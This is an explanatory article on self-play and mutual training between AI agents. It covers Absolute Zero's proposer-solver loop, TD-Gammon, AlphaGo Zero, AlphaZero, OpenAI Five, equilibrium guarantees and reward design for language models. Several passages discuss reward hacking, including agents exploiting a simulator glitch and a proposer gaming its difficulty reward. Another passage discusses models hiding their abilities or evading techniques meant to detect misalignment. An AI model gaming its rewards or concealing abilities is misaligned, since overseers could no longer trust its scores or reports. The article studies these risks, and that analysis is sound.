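# Self-play and mutual training between two AI agents: speed, complexity and checking

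## What does it mean for two AI agents to train each other?

Mutual training is a machine learning method in which two AI agents each supply part of the other's training material, such as a move to respond to, a problem to solve or a grade for finished work. An agent is a trained system that chooses actions or writes answers. The two agents may be separate models, or one model that alternates between both roles. In self-play, the best-known form of mutual training, a system learns from games or exchanges with copies or earlier versions of itself, as the program AlphaZero did in chess and Go. Researchers now apply the same idea to large language models, partly because good practice problems written by people are scarce.

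### One round of training

Suppose one agent, the proposer, writes a short program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers, sorts the rest from largest to smallest and adds the top two. The proposer also supplies the input 3, 7, 7, 2. A computer runs the program and stores the output, which is 10. The other agent, the solver, has to predict the output from the program and the input. If it forgets to remove the duplicate 7, it will answer 14. The computer compares the prediction with the stored output, both agents receive a score, and training adjusts both before the next round. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this procedure in *Absolute Zero*, with one language model in both roles, though the program above is only an illustration.

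An agent's policy is its rule for acting. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as a map from the stage of the game and the player's position to a probability for each possible action. For example, a solver's policy might give "14" a probability of 0.7 and "10" a probability of 0.2. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, which is the score that training is meant to raise. An update then changes the agent's weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its policy) to make well-rewarded actions more likely. If "10" earns more reward than "14", it should become the more likely answer after enough rounds.

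Leaving some fixed penalties aside, the solver's reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. To set the proposer's reward, Zhao and colleagues measure the solver's success rate, s, over several attempts at each task. The proposer receives 1 − s, or 0 if the solver never gets the task right. For example, the proposer receives 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, and 0 if it succeeds in all eight or none.

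This produces a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that follows the learner's ability. Once the solver reliably handles duplicates, the proposer stops earning reward for programs of that kind and has to propose something else. A curriculum can also arise without a proposer. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps. The seekers later found a glitch in the simulator that let them ride on top of the boxes.

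That last trick comes close to reward hacking, which means raising the training score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The proposer's reward could be hacked too. Zhao and colleagues use 1 − s, the solver's failure rate, as a stand-in for how much the solver would learn from the task. A program full of tedious arithmetic that the solver gets right one time in eight earns the proposer 0.875, whether or not the solver learns anything from it.

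### What one agent gives the other

An agent can train another by opposing it, setting it tasks, teaching it or judging its work. The choice largely determines how much the two agents' interests conflict.

Games are the case of opposition. Chess and Go are zero-sum games: one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the conflict is complete. The natural resting point for training is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as two inequalities. Let μ and ν be the policies of the two players, and let R(μ, ν) be the average amount that the player using ν pays to the player using μ. The pair (μ*, ν*) is an equilibrium if, for every μ and ν,

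R(μ, ν*) ≤ R(μ*, ν*) ≤ R(μ*, ν).

At equilibrium, neither player can get a better result by switching strategy while the other player's strategy stays the same. In rock-paper-scissors, this means both players choose at random, with a probability of one third for each move. If an agent instead plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent can exploit it by always playing paper, which wins an average of a quarter of a point per round.

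Both players in a game can run on the same weights. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in a symmetric game, turning the board around is enough to let one policy play either side. Every game then yields experience from both sides, and the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. The players can also use separate weights, which may be necessary when their roles differ.

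When one agent proposes tasks for the other to solve, their interests conflict only partly. Under the rewards above, a solver with success rate s averages s and the proposer gets 1 − s, except that both get nothing when s = 0. For any other s, the rewards add up to 1, so the game is effectively zero-sum. Only the rule about impossible tasks keeps the proposer from being a pure opponent. Without it, the proposer's best move would be to set a problem that the solver can never solve. Zhao and colleagues use shared weights, but two separate models would also fit the definition. One drawback of sharing is that the model never practises on kinds of program that it never proposes.

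One agent teaches the other through lessons and feedback, or the two teach each other as peers. The agents' interests mostly agree, because the teacher's reward rises when the pupil does better. Teacher and pupil usually have separate weights, because the teacher needs to know something the pupil doesn't. Peers can be varied copies of one model.

Two agents with the same interests can still end up with a bad result. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both go for the stag. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing, so if each expects the other to chase hares, both will chase hares, and this is also an equilibrium. A pupil that ignores feedback and a teacher that gives worthless feedback can be stuck in the same way, because neither gains by changing alone.

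Finally, a judge can give a generator marks. The generator is rewarded for high marks and the judge, if it also learns, for accurate ones. These goals are compatible as long as good work is the easiest way to get a high mark, but they conflict once a misleading answer works just as well. One model can both write and mark, but it then makes the same mistakes in both jobs. A solver that forgets about duplicates will probably accept 14 when it acts as judge. Using separate weights reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Zhao and colleagues avoid learned reward models (networks that predict a score) because they consider them prone to hacking. The training is mutual only if the generator's answers also change the judge. A judge whose weights never change is better described as a verifier, meaning whatever decides if an answer is right.

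These kinds can mix. In debate, for instance, two agents oppose each other in argument and a judge decides between them.

### A partner that helps

An informal proposal from July 2025, which includes no experiments, outlines a training scheme based on help. The scheme is meant to make a strong model helpful without the usual method, in which a reward model trained on human feedback scores the model's replies.

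Call the weaker model A and the stronger one B. A receives a request, drafts a solution, and either sends it to B or asks B questions about it. B works on the problem too, then replies with answers or feedback. It may also read A's reasoning and suggest new ideas. A then writes a second solution, and B's reward depends on how much better it is than the first. If the reward is the difference between their grades, an improvement from 0.4 to 0.7 earns B 0.3. Unlike an opponent or a proposer, B has nothing to gain from a bad final answer.

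The main claimed benefit is that this setup discourages flattery. Any plausible grader has flaws, and a model graded directly can learn to exploit them. Here, B is not rewarded for praising A's draft unless the next draft is better. B could still steer A towards an answer that exploits the grader, but A would have to go along with it or fail to notice, and the proposal relies on people noticing. As a safeguard against B simply handing over the solution, a still weaker model, C, receives the problem, A's draft and B's reply. If C can now solve the problem, but could not do so from A's draft alone, B has given too much help.

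One commenter saw the scheme as a form of scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot easily judge), with the usual strengths and weaknesses of such methods. The commenter also saw an added drawback: the bigger model would be set aside to align the smaller one, the reverse of what companies want. The author replied that B is the model being trained and A is only its practice partner. The commenter then thought the idea was practical enough to test, but better suited to a B that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning than to one that is already deceptive.

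As it stands, the scheme trains only B, which learns from A's revisions, while A keeps nothing from the round. A suggested extension would make the training mutual by also training A to call for help when a problem is too hard, where it might otherwise cheat. However, B's reward is larger when the first draft is worse, so if both models trained on the improvement, they could learn to write bad first drafts. Grading A on its final answer alone would remove that incentive, but the grader's flaws would remain, one step further from B.

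The same author also suggests a version with peers. Researchers would make many noisy copies of one model, let the copies attempt a task, and have the original study their attempts for useful ideas. More varied attempts should make it harder for a model to hide its abilities or avoid exploring certain solutions, but what the model learns on one task might carry over less well to the next. The author also worries that training this way might make a model immune to the very similar techniques researchers use to uncover misaligned models.

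### What "faster" and "complex" can mean

People who call mutual training fast may mean that it takes fewer hours, needs less human data, or needs fewer training examples. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

A claim about the speed of mutual training should state what is being measured, such as human-curated problems, training examples or hours, and what the method is being compared with. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the models trained on no human-curated problems, while the models they were compared with used between 2,000 and 484,000, so the saving in human data was large. (The base model had already learned from a great deal of human text.) Training still took many examples. Each update used a batch of 384 samples, so 200 updates used roughly 77,000, and the model had to generate nearly all the tasks itself. The method also uses computing time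 to write tasks and to attempt them repeatedly to gauge their difficulty. A ready-made dataset would save that computing time, but people would need time to write it.

"Complex" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the tasks get harder, but how hard a task is depends on who is solving it. If the solver fails three quarters of the proposer's tasks at both the start and the end of training, both roles may have improved a great deal, or neither may have improved at all. A fixed test from outside the pair can show which happened, since the success rate within the pair is the same either way.

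Complexity may also refer to the outputs, which can grow longer or more tangled. In *Absolute Zero*, the model's answers grew longer over training. They grew most when the model had to find an input that would make a given program produce a given output, because it tried one candidate after another until one worked. They grew only modestly when it had to predict an output. Answer length here reflects how the model solved the problem much more than how deep the problem was.

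The training process itself may also become harder to predict, because each agent is part of the other's environment and changes with every update. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always counters its opponent's latest strategy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without getting stronger. According to the 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning*, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, where both players see everything. In other games, such as poker, it can cycle or oscillate and produce a policy that opponents can easily exploit.

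### When a loop is unchecked

A check from outside the pair can apply to the tasks, the answers or the agents that come out of a round. In chess, the rules determine who won, whatever either player's network predicted. In the programming example, the Python interpreter acts as a data gate, a filter on which tasks may enter training. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. It also establishes the right answer, which gives the solver a grounded reward, one that comes from something outside the two agents. The loop therefore has a check even though no person reads the tasks. But running the program shows only that the output is 10, not whether the exercise was worth doing or what else the model learned from it. To find that out, someone has to test the agents themselves.

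An unchecked loop is mutual training in which no person or independent verifier tests the tasks, the answers or the resulting agents before the next round begins. The programming example would become one if nobody ran the program or tested the solver afterwards, and the solver's most common answer counted as correct. Researchers call this a self-consistency reward, a score for agreeing with the model's own other answers. If six of eight attempts overlook the duplicates, 14 is scored as correct. The update then makes the solver more likely to answer 14 and less likely to answer 10 in the next round.

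## How fast has self-play learned in games, and under what conditions?

The rules of a board game determine who wins, so a mistake that both players share can't become the right answer. Researchers have used games to test self-play since the 1950s for this reason. In the simplest form of self-play, an agent always competes against its latest version. *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as the famous early case. The later systems TD-Gammon, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and OpenAI Five all reached or approached the level of the best human players. Their training took from hours to months, but the system that trained in hours used more than 5,000 specialised chips.

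### TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s built around a small neural network. The network estimates how likely each outcome of the game is from a given position. The program plays both sides, scoring every legal move and choosing the best one.

The network learns from the gap between one estimate and the next. Suppose it estimates White's chance of winning at 50%, and then at 60% one move later. The update raises its estimate for the earlier position and makes smaller corrections for positions further back. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Over many games, information about who won spreads back from the final positions to the opening.

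The network started with random weights, and its early games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, while games between people usually take 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, it learned basic tactics, such as hitting an opponent's exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, the best network that saw only the raw board played at a strong intermediate level, about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-designed features.

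To improve the self-play network, Tesauro added Neurogammon's features to it. Version 1.0 lost by 13 points over 51 games against leading players, and version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Forty games is a small sample in a game with dice, but experts who analysed individual moves also rated the program highly. Many of them changed how they played certain opening rolls because of it.

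Tech Monitor reported that TD-Gammon ran on an IBM RS/6000 workstation. According to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, a version with expert features stopped improving with further training after about 1,500,000 games.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

TD-Gammon learned from its own estimates and the final result. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the company DeepMind, also learned from a search that looked ahead from each position. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it from random weights and gave it no human games. One round of training works as follows:

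1. **Search.** In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position. The search favours moves that have led to good positions, with a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried.
2. **Play.** The program picks a move at random, giving more weight to moves that the simulations tried more often. It plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
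3. **Train.** An update brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its prediction of the result closer to the actual result.
4. **Repeat.** The updated network guides the searches in the next games.

For example, suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3. Move A captures some stones, but the opponent can capture more a few moves later. The search finds this reply and shifts its simulations towards B, ending with 400 visits to A and 1,200 to B. The search's probabilities are then 0.25 and 0.75, and the network trains towards those. The next time it sees a similar position, the network will rate A lower from the start, and the search can spend more simulations on other lines.

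The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move a, p(a) and π(a) are the probabilities given by the network and the search. If the network predicted 0.2 and then lost, the first term is 1.44. In the example with moves A and B, the second term falls from 0.99 to 0.56 if the network comes to match the search exactly. The last term discourages large weights θ, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training games.

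The raw network learns from the search, although both use the same weights. The search is stronger because it applies the network to many later positions, where the consequences of a bad move are easier to see. It also averages the evaluations, so a mistake about one position matters less. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the rules determine the exact result. Each update moves the network a little closer to the search, but a better network also improves the search, so the network still has something to learn in the next round.

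A trained network can be much stronger with search than without it. Silver and colleagues measured the difference on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. At the end of the longest training run, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. Even without search, it was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 and was rated 3,144.

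The training loop doesn't guarantee that each update improves the network, so AlphaGo Zero tested each new network against the best one so far. The new network took over generating training games only if it won more than 55% of the test games. DeepMind dropped this test in AlphaZero, which always used its latest weights.

### Hours, games and chips

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it by 100 games to 0 after 72 hours. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had trained for several months. A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and produced a program that beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

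To see how much self-play contributed, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. Self-play needed no human game records, but it still took a lot of practice, with 4.9 million games in the three-day run.

DeepMind (2017) also reported that the hardware needed to play a game fell from 176 graphics processors for AlphaGo Fan to four tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks) for AlphaGo Zero. It credited both better chips and better algorithms. These figures cover only running the finished program, and training it takes far more hardware.

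AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports using 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 64 to train the network. AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo in less than two, and AlphaGo Lee after eight. After the full training run, it won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none.

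AlphaZero played roughly 20 million games in its four hours of chess training. A person playing five games a day would need about 11,000 years to play as many. AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to generate the games, so a single chip would have needed 20,000 hours, or more than two years. It learned quickly in calendar time because it played so many games at once, but it learned much less from each game than a person does.

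How quickly self-play overtakes a rival program also depends on the rival's strength. *Learning to Play* (2026) estimates that shogi has about 10⁷¹ positions and chess about 10⁴⁷, yet AlphaZero overtook the best shogi program sooner than the best chess program. Shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions, whereas chess programs had been improving for two decades since the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

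Self-play took much longer to learn Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base and each team sees only part of the map. A game lasts about 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions from the program, compared with about 150 moves in Go. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI Five for 180 days spread over ten months. Each second of training, the system learned from around a million frames, or roughly nine hours of play at normal speed. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0 in a version limited to 17 of the 117 playable characters, with a few items removed.

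| System | Calendar time | Amount of play | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, raw board only | – | 200,000 games | RS/6000 workstation |
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 3 days | 4.9 million games | 700,000 updates on 2,048 positions each |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million games | 3.1 million updates on 2,048 positions each |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million games | 5,064 TPUs |
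| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million games | 5,064 TPUs |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million games | 5,064 TPUs |
| OpenAI Five | 180 days, over 10 months | about 1 million frames per second | 770 petaflop/s-days |

A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day.

OpenAI Five took ten months to train, and much of that time went into working out the setup. The team changed the program or the game environment about every two weeks, and adapted the existing network each time to avoid starting again. They later used the same method to train a new agent from scratch in the final environment. This took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, and the new agent won over 98% of its games against the original.

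More computing can shorten training further, but with diminishing returns. Berner and colleagues found that, early in training, using eight times as much data per update let the agent reach a given skill level about 2.5 times sooner, so the total computation needed roughly tripled.

### What the games made easy

These systems relied on exact rules. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the complete rules of each game, and its search used them to determine the position after each move, whether the game was over and who had won. If the program had to guess the results of its moves, errors could accumulate as it searched further ahead.

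Self-play also needs a result that is scored automatically and correctly, as in chess. For OpenAI Five, winning alone gave too little feedback over Dota 2's long games, so the team used their knowledge of the game to add points for things such as collecting resources. They found that these additions were important for successful training. In principle, an agent can collect such points without getting better at winning. The matches against professionals tested whether OpenAI Five had learned to win.

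Simulation must also take little time and computing power. Tesauro pointed out that a backgammon program can generate unlimited experience without a physical board, whereas a program that trades in financial markets may have only a fixed amount of historical data. The OpenAI Five experiments suggest how important a constant supply of new games is. Using each piece of game data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent at all.

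Finally, the games must expose the agent to enough different situations. In backgammon, the dice provide this variety. Without them, two copies of an agent might visit only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that still works against itself. Tesauro noted that researchers had seen such failures in checkers and Go, and suggested that games without dice would need another source of randomness. AlphaZero gets it by adding random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search. Dice also help end backgammon games, even between random players. AlphaZero's designers set a maximum length for its games, because a game that never ends gives no reward.

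Berner and colleagues hypothesize that their methods could work in any zero-sum contest, where two teams have opposed interests, if hundreds of thousands of copies of the contest can run in parallel. Most tasks that people do outside games don't meet these conditions.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses a Nash equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to average at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The value is what the player would average if both players used equilibrium strategies. It is zero in a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors, so the player can't lose on average, even to an opponent that it never met in training and that knows its strategy. MacQueen (2023) states the same guarantee for two-player constant-sum games, in which the payoffs always add up to the same number.

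The guarantee doesn't mean the player wins by as much as possible. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even, while always playing paper would win every round. The guarantee also applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, and in a game as large as Go nobody can check this by trying every possible opponent.

With three or more players, no such guarantee exists. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player whose choice differs from the other two pays each of them one point. Choosing at random is an equilibrium, and everyone then averages zero. But if two of the players switch together to always choosing heads, the third, still playing the equilibrium strategy, matches them half the time and pays two points the other half, for an average loss of one point per round.

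Cooperative games have a similar problem. Suppose two agents learn to drive towards each other on a narrow road, and score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they crash. One pair may learn to keep left and another to keep right, and both pairs will score perfectly. But an agent from the first pair will crash into an agent from the second. Through self-play, each agent has learned a convention that works with its own partner, and the score within the pair doesn't show that a stranger might follow a different one.

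Self-play can still work well without the guarantee. Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, used it to beat professionals at poker with more than two players. OpenAI Five's game has ten characters, but its setup is closer to the two-player case. Copies of one policy control all five characters on a team, so they never have to cooperate with a different policy, and each team's reward is reduced by whatever the other team earned.

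### Why the latest opponent is not enough

Even in a two-player zero-sum game, the training method matters. A rock-paper-scissors agent that always counters its latest strategy will cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. Each new strategy beats the previous one but still loses every round to the right reply.

In fictitious play, the agent instead chooses the best reply to the record of all its past moves. Suppose it starts with rock and changes its move whenever two replies tie for best. Its first nine moves are one rock, two papers, three scissors and three more rocks, for a total of four rocks, two papers and three scissors. After 900 moves, the totals are 301 rocks, 299 papers and 300 scissors.

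The agent still cycles through rock, paper and scissors, and only its average frequency of each move approaches one third. To be hard to exploit, it therefore has to choose moves at random in the proportions it has played them so far. After 900 moves, an opponent who knows those proportions can win only about a thousandth of a point per round against this strategy, compared with a full point when the opponent knows the agent is about to play rock.

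The distinction applies to other learning methods too. No-regret algorithms do at least as well on average, over time, as the best single fixed choice would have done. *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play* points out that this guarantee covers the average over time, and that even a stricter version doesn't ensure that play settles at an equilibrium. Its counterexample is matching pennies, a game in which each player picks heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't.

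Averaging strategies is harder with neural networks, because averaging two sets of weights generally doesn't produce a network that behaves like a mixture of the two strategies. A practical substitute is to keep old versions as opponents. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so it would lose some reward if an old strategy beat its new one. The final agent was the latest policy, not an average of past policies as in fictitious play.

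OpenAI Five still had weaknesses. When OpenAI opened it to the public for four days, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games but lost 42, to 29 different teams. The wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Without those, it won about 99%.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, used a league of agents, each trained to beat a particular subset of the others. Some were exploiters, which look for strategies that beat particular opponents even if they are poor in general. For example, an exploiter might learn a risky early attack that works only against an agent that neglects its defence. That agent then has to learn to defend against the attack while still beating its other opponents. Unlike past versions of the agent, which preserve strategies it has already used, exploiters can find weaknesses it has not yet encountered.

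### The spinning top

AlphaZero trained without a league or old opponents, and AlphaGo Zero improved without the oscillations that earlier research had led people to expect. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation.

Czarnecki and colleagues separate two features of a game. A game is transitive to the extent that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C, so players can be ranked by skill. It is cyclic to the extent that strategies beat each other in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers propose that in the games people enjoy, cycles are most common at middling levels of skill and become rarer towards either extreme. If height stands for skill and width for the number of strategies that form cycles, such a game has the shape of a spinning top.

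The cycles in the middle can be very long. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains one with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Each strategy first places stones on its own half of the board in a pattern that encodes a number. It then reads the opponent's number and looks up in a fixed table whether to play to win or lose on purpose. With the right table, each strategy beats the one before it, and the first beats the last. Hardly anyone would play Go this way, but an agent could in theory keep beating its previous version for a very long time without getting any better.

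The proof shows only that such cycles exist. To test for the spinning-top shape, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled roughly 1,000 agents per game, mostly from standard search programs of varying strength, and recorded how they did against each other. The shape appeared in all the real games they studied, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and a small version of Go. But even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ possible strategies, so the sample leaves out most of them, and the exact shape depends partly on which agents the researchers chose.

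They then simulated learning with populations of different sizes. Each population started with the weakest agents, and at each step the weakest agent that could beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations cycled through strategies without getting stronger. Larger ones got stronger, but then became stuck in a cycle below the best level. Above a critical size, which varied from game to game, populations reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment. A population of one was enough in a purely transitive game, but no size was enough in the disc game, an artificial game designed to be cyclic.

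This may explain why AlphaZero did not need a league. Search makes even a mediocre network play fairly well, so training spends less time at the middle skill levels, where strategies vary most and an agent needs many different opponents. Learning from human games before self-play can have the same effect. Czarnecki and colleagues interpret several earlier projects this way, but they assume that each project's final agent was close to the best possible.

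Designers also can't use their result to work out how many opponents they need, because the critical size depends on the number of strategies at the widest part of the top, and finding that number would require working through the whole game. A league can therefore be too small without anyone noticing until an outsider plays a style that none of its members use, as happened when opponents that looked weak beat superhuman Go programs.

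## How do two language-model roles train each other, and what do they gain?

In chess or Go, the rules set the problem and determine who won, but two language-model roles need another source of tasks and another way to check answers. In Absolute Zero, a proposer writes programming tasks, a solver attempts them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. A model with 7 billion weights gained about 10 points on coding and mathematics tests this way, without practising on problems written by people. In experiments with short programs like these, most of the gain comes from the solver's practice, and training the proposer adds a point or two.

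### Earlier pairs of learners

Mutual training outside games is older than today's language models. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, paired an English-to-French model with a French-to-English one. One model translates an English sentence into French, and the other translates the result back. The English-to-French model receives the reward

r = αr₁ + (1 − α)r₂.

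Here r₁ is a fixed language model's score for how natural the French sentence is, and r₂ is the log-probability that the French-to-English model gives to the original sentence. The researchers set α to 0.005, so the reward depended mostly on r₂, the round-trip score. Each update adjusts both models, and the next round can start from a French sentence.

Round-trip translation lets the two models train on text that nobody has translated. But a good round trip doesn't prove that the translation is right. If one model swapped "cat" and "dog" and the other swapped them back, the French would sound natural and the original sentence would return intact. Starting both models from human translations, as Xia and colleagues did, makes such matching errors less likely.

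BLEU scores measure how closely a translation matches a human one. From French to English, ordinary training on 1.2 million translated sentence pairs scored 22.27 BLEU, and a further week of dual learning raised this to 27.50. Ordinary training on all 12 million pairs scored 27.49, so the untranslated text made up for the missing 90% of the pairs. From English to French, dual learning on the smaller set reached 28.73, short of the 29.92 from ordinary training on the full set. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) describes a later system that used the same idea to learn from untranslated Chinese text.

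Two models can also learn from the probabilities they each assign to wrong answers. *Deep Mutual Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2017) trained pairs of image classifiers. Each network learned to predict the correct label and to match the probabilities its partner gave to all the other labels. If a picture shows a fox, both networks learn "fox" from the label, but they may differ on whether "wolf" or "dog" is the next most likely answer, and each can learn from the other's estimate.

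On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a network called MobileNet scored 73.65% when it trained alone. Two MobileNets that trained together scored 76.21% and 76.10%. Even a network with 36.5 million weights improved slightly, from 78.69% to 78.96%, when it trained with a partner that had only half a million. The method still needs a human label for every picture, and the labels keep the two networks from settling on the same wrong answers.

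*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, describes the closest forerunner of today's proposers and solvers. In a simulated environment, an agent named Alice proposes a task and another named Bob has to do it. Alice should choose states Bob has trouble reaching, even if he has seen them many times. Together they create a curriculum without a human designer, and Bob gets useful practice even when the tasks people care about rarely give any reward.

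### Three kinds of programming task

Absolute Zero builds each task from a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. Zhao and colleagues use three kinds of task. The earlier example, a program that removes duplicates from a list and adds the two largest numbers left, can illustrate all of them:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input 3, 7, 7, 2. It has to predict the output, 10.
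- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output 10, and has to find an input. Several inputs may work, so the computer runs the program on whatever the solver suggests. The list 4, 6 would also count as correct.
- In induction, the solver sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program. The computer then tests it on inputs that the solver hasn't seen. A program that only stores the answers for 3, 7, 7, 2 and 5, 1, 5 would fail on 9, 9, 4, where the right output is 13.

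For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the computer supplies the output. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. The computer checks that the program runs on those inputs, but nothing checks the description, so a misleading one can enter training.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer also sees a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. The researchers supplied one program, which returns its input unchanged, and the model wrote everything after that.

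The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. These penalties teach the model to keep to the format without changing which answers are best.

### Why equal scores teach nothing

A reward has to differ from other rewards to be useful. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for language models, the solver attempts the same task several times. The update then depends on each attempt's advantage,

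A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58, so the update makes the successful answers more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0, so the attempts use computing time without contributing to the update.

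*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often all the attempts in a group get the same score. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight attempts, that is less than 1% when p is 1/2, 34% when p is 1/8, and 92% when p is 1/100.

Absolute Zero compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task, instead of using GRPO. Eight failures on one deduction task can still affect the weights if the solver did better on other deduction tasks. But if all eight failed in the right format, they got the same score, so the update can't favour the attempts that came closest.

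### Rewarding the right difficulty

A proposer should avoid tasks that the solver always or never gets right. Absolute Zero sets the proposer's reward to 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, except that the reward is zero when the solver never succeeds. With eight attempts, the reward is highest, at 0.875, when the solver succeeds once, and drops to zero when it doesn't succeed at all.

In Explorer-Zero, a later system, the difficulty part of the reward is instead 1 − |2s − 1|, which is highest when half the attempts succeed. The table compares the two. Its last column treats the share of successes as the solver's true success rate.

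| Successes in eight attempts | Absolute Zero's reward | Explorer-Zero's difficulty reward | Chance that eight new attempts all score the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 34% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Under GRPO, a task that the solver gets right half the time is the least likely to waste a group of attempts. Absolute Zero's reward favours harder tasks than that, though chance softens the effect. If the solver has a one in eight chance on each attempt, it will fail all eight about a third of the time, and the proposer then earns nothing. Its average reward for such a task is only 0.53. For a true success rate p, the average over many sets of eight attempts is

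(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸,

which is highest, at about 0.65, when p is roughly 0.26. With 64 attempts per task, the best p falls to about 0.06. Measuring difficulty more precisely would therefore push the proposer towards tasks that are closer to impossible.

Both formulas depend only on how often the solver succeeds, so tedious arithmetic can still earn as much as an instructive puzzle.

### What Absolute Zero gained

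Zhao and colleagues evaluated their models on three coding tests and six mathematics tests, none of which the models had trained on. The overall score averages the coding and mathematics scores. The Qwen models in the table had already learned from large amounts of code. "3B" means 3 billion weights.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
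| Qwen2.5 7B coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

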